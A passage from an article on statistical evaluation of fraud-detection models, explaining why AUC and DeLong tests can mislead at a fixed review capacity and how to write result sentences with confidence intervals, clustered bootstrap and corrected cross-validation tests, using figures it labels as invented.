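| The 20 lowest-ranked frauds rise by 5 points, and ten frauds of $2,000 replace ten of $100 among the alerts | 80 | 920 | +$19,000 |

Model B's AUC is 0.955 in every row and would be significantly higher than model A's under DeLong's test (p below 0.002). But in the third row, model B catches half as many frauds as model A, and all its gains are in frauds ranked too low for anyone to review.

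These cases are deliberately extreme. Two similar models would usually differ by a few frauds among the alerts, and the team would need a bootstrap confidence interval for that difference too.

A lender has a similar problem when it can accept only some of its applicants. The credit-scoring study *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) reports the AUC together with the share of accepted applicants who fail to repay, averaged over acceptance rates of 20% to 40%. The fraud team could report the frauds caught and the money saved at its review capacity.

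### A sentence for reporting the result

A reader needs the number of positives, the size of the difference, its interval, the test and the unit of analysis, meaning what the test treats as independent. With invented figures, a fraud team could write:

> On 240,000 card payments from April 2026 (412 frauds on 350 cards), model A had an AUC of 0.950 and model B had an AUC of 0.955. The difference was 0.005 (95% confidence interval −0.005 to 0.015; p = 0.34, two-sided DeLong test on frozen models, with variance clustered by card).

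The interval is too wide for the team to call the models equal, unless it had set a wide enough equivalence margin in advance. A second sentence can cover the alerts:

> Among the 2,400 highest-scoring payments, model B found 231 frauds and model A found 226, a difference of 5 (95% confidence interval −9 to 19, paired bootstrap over cards).

For clustered data, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends resampling groups, which here means resampling whole cards.

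A team that compares training methods by cross-validation needs a different sentence:

> Over 30 repetitions of 5-fold cross-validation, method B's AUC was higher by 0.005 on average (95% confidence interval −0.005 to 0.015; p = 0.33, two-sided corrected resampled t-test on 150 fold differences).

These figures are based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.010 for the 150 differences. An ordinary paired t-test on those differences would give a p-value below 0.001, so the sentence has to name the exact test.
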